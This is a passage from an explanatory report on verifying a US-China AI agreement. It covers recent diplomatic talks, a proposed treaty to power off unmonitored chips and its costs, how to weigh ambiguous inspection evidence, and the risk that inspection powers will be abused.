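Official talks between the United States and China have not yet addressed verification. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, but the two are otherwise almost identical.

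ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at that summit, though analysts thought the working-level contacts were significant. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

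Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The promise would be extremely hard to verify, because an inspector would have to see how a rival's military commands its weapons. The two leaders probably agreed to it easily because nobody asked for inspection.

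It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place as a separate meeting. The leaders' next chance to talk is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Competition over chips has meanwhile intensified. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent considers an American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models and thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. A government that believes this has little reason to give up that lead in exchange for inspections.

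Daley suggests a smaller bargain that might suit such rivals better. Each country would declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other monitor it. Neither would have to stop a declared run, so the bargain would not slow a race between them. A joint secretariat would compare the declarations with the chip registry and request access where something looked wrong. This would give both sides warning, which is useful if each expects the other to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to become permanent. It would also give inspectors practice before they had to verify an actual limit on training.

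### Switching off what nobody can verify

If governments decided to stop before the monitoring tools were ready, they would need a much blunter method. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI propose one in the draft treaty whose training limits appeared in the previous section. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous AI research until development could proceed safely, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Members would move their AI chips to monitored sites and power off any chips the verifier could not check.

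Powering chips off largely avoids the conflict between openness and security. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off, and so can't be training anything, without learning what it used to run. They would need seals, cameras and someone to check the power supply. Gathering the remaining chips into fewer places lets a small inspectorate keep inspectors at each site permanently, as the United States did at Votkinsk.

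The cost would be high. At a rent of $2 an hour, a million idle H100s represent

1,000,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $17.5 billion a year

in lost computing. If half of the roughly 20 million frontier chips counted earlier were switched off, the loss would be around $175 billion a year, though rents would change a great deal in such a world. Moving chips would also be slow. A million H100s need about 1 GW of power, and few monitored sites could provide that at short notice, so many chips would have to stay off while builders caught up.

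Ordinary users might lose less than these sums suggest. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its service, a million H100s could produce about 1.5 billion tokens a second, or about 16,000 a day for every person on Earth. Most everyday use of AI could therefore continue on a small part of today's stock of AI chips. AI companies, their investors, and customers who run large numbers of AI agents would lose the most.

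Several objections remain even if governments accept the cost:

- **The chips stay where their owner can seize them.** A state that expelled the inspectors would have its chips neatly gathered in a few large sites. With 100,000 H100s, it could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. The other side would know at once, which is much better than a secret violation, but it would have little time to react.
- **The pause fixes the ranking.** The country that is behind may see the treaty as a way to keep it there, while the leader gives up its chance to extend the lead.
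- **The limits reach far down.** Clusters of more than 16 H100s would have to register. Sixteen cost about $480,000, so the rule would cover many universities and fairly small companies.
- **Research is harder to police than chips.** A ban on dangerous research needs someone to watch what scientists work on, which is a much greater intrusion than counting processors.

Whether the plan is worth it depends almost entirely on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and governments do not currently act as if they share MIRI's view of that risk. The plan looks more realistic as preparation for an emergency. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, in the first case between bitter rivals. A frightening AI accident could do the same, and governments could then switch chips off long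 before engineers finished the better tools.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

When inspectors find a problem, it will probably be one that could have an innocent cause, such as a missing certificate, a batch of unregistered chips or a re-run job whose numbers don't match. They will rarely find an undeclared training run in progress.

A single alarm is weak evidence when violations are rare. Suppose that 2% of sites are cheating, and that a check flags 90% of cheating sites and 10% of honest ones. A flagged site then has only a 16% chance of being a cheater. If a second, equally accurate check that fails for unrelated reasons also flags the site, the chance rises to 62%, and a third such flag raises it to 94%. The parties therefore need a way to get more evidence quickly before anyone makes an accusation.

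Cold War procedures for resolving suspected violations were far too slow for an AI agreement. In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The United States said its location broke the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking spacecraft, and admitted the violation only in 1989. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a state that starts cheating after one year catches up in 8.6 months. If inspectors are equally likely to notice the first sign at any point in that period, and settling the matter takes two months, then 23% of the signs come too late to settle the matter before the state catches up. A 60% chance of detection then becomes a 46% chance of detection in time, which is below what deterrence required in the earlier example.

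Who decides a case matters as much as how quickly it is decided. Nuclear inspectors report to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto action there. Daley's joint secretariat could establish facts, and a chair from a third country could stop a panel from splitting evenly. Each government would still make the final judgment for itself, since either can leave the agreement. An outside body is useful mainly because other countries and skeptics at home would find it harder to dismiss its findings as a pretext.

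Daley proposes that the parties define in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. Baker and colleagues add a rule that refusing to cooperate is itself a violation. Inspectors would probably need this rule, because without it a cheater could keep them out and then argue that they had proved nothing.

The US and China could use their new incident channel to first ask each other about a suspicious finding. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* offers a fuller design, with technical, industry and cybersecurity groups on both sides and a joint review after each incident.

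The first response to a suspicious finding should be inexpensive and easy to reverse. For example, the operator could switch off the suspect chips while inspectors investigate, which would stop a possible violation immediately without requiring either side to accuse the other of lying. Switching off 10,000 H100s for two weeks would cost about $6.7 million at $2 per chip-hour, and the agreement could require that the operator be compensated if the alarm proved false.

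A proven violation needs a harsher response. A threat to resume development is not fully believable from a state that signed because it thought the race could be fatal. A cheater might expect the other side to only complain, especially about a small violation. Lesser penalties, such as more inspections, closing the site, or ending chip deliveries, are easier to believe, although ending deliveries would hurt China less as it makes more of its own chips.

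An honest state also needs a way to prove that it has complied. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991, without international witnesses or adequate records. Iraq could never prove the destruction, and its supposed weapons became the main public justification for the 2003 invasion. A state that scraps old chips or dismantles a data center should therefore want inspectors to watch.

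### The power that inspection creates

A system that can find secret AI projects can also be abused. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation, and concentrate information and power. Network taps at a data center sit on the cables that carry people's private conversations with AI models. A program that rewards informants can make researchers afraid to talk to each other. A government that decides which chips may run also has power over every company and laboratory that depends on them, and could use that power to hurt critics or favor friends.

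Baker and colleagues propose several safeguards. Confidential analysis would keep most of the data away from inspectors. Both sides would vet the taps and sensors closely and restrict what they can do. Whistleblowers would report in private and only on a narrow set of violations, which lowers the risk of leaks and of a general culture of informing. Where a verification tool can also enforce the rules, several parties would have to approve any enforcement. Getting their approval takes time, though, and the response to a violation may have to come within weeks.

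They would also limit verification to operators that use thousands of high-end chips for months. This is probably the most important protection for ordinary people, because it is simple and doesn't depend on inspectors behaving well. It is also the hardest to keep. MIRI's registration threshold is already far lower, at 16 chips, and better algorithms will keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given capability. Governments would then have to choose between monitoring many more people and accepting that some dangerous projects are too small to detect.
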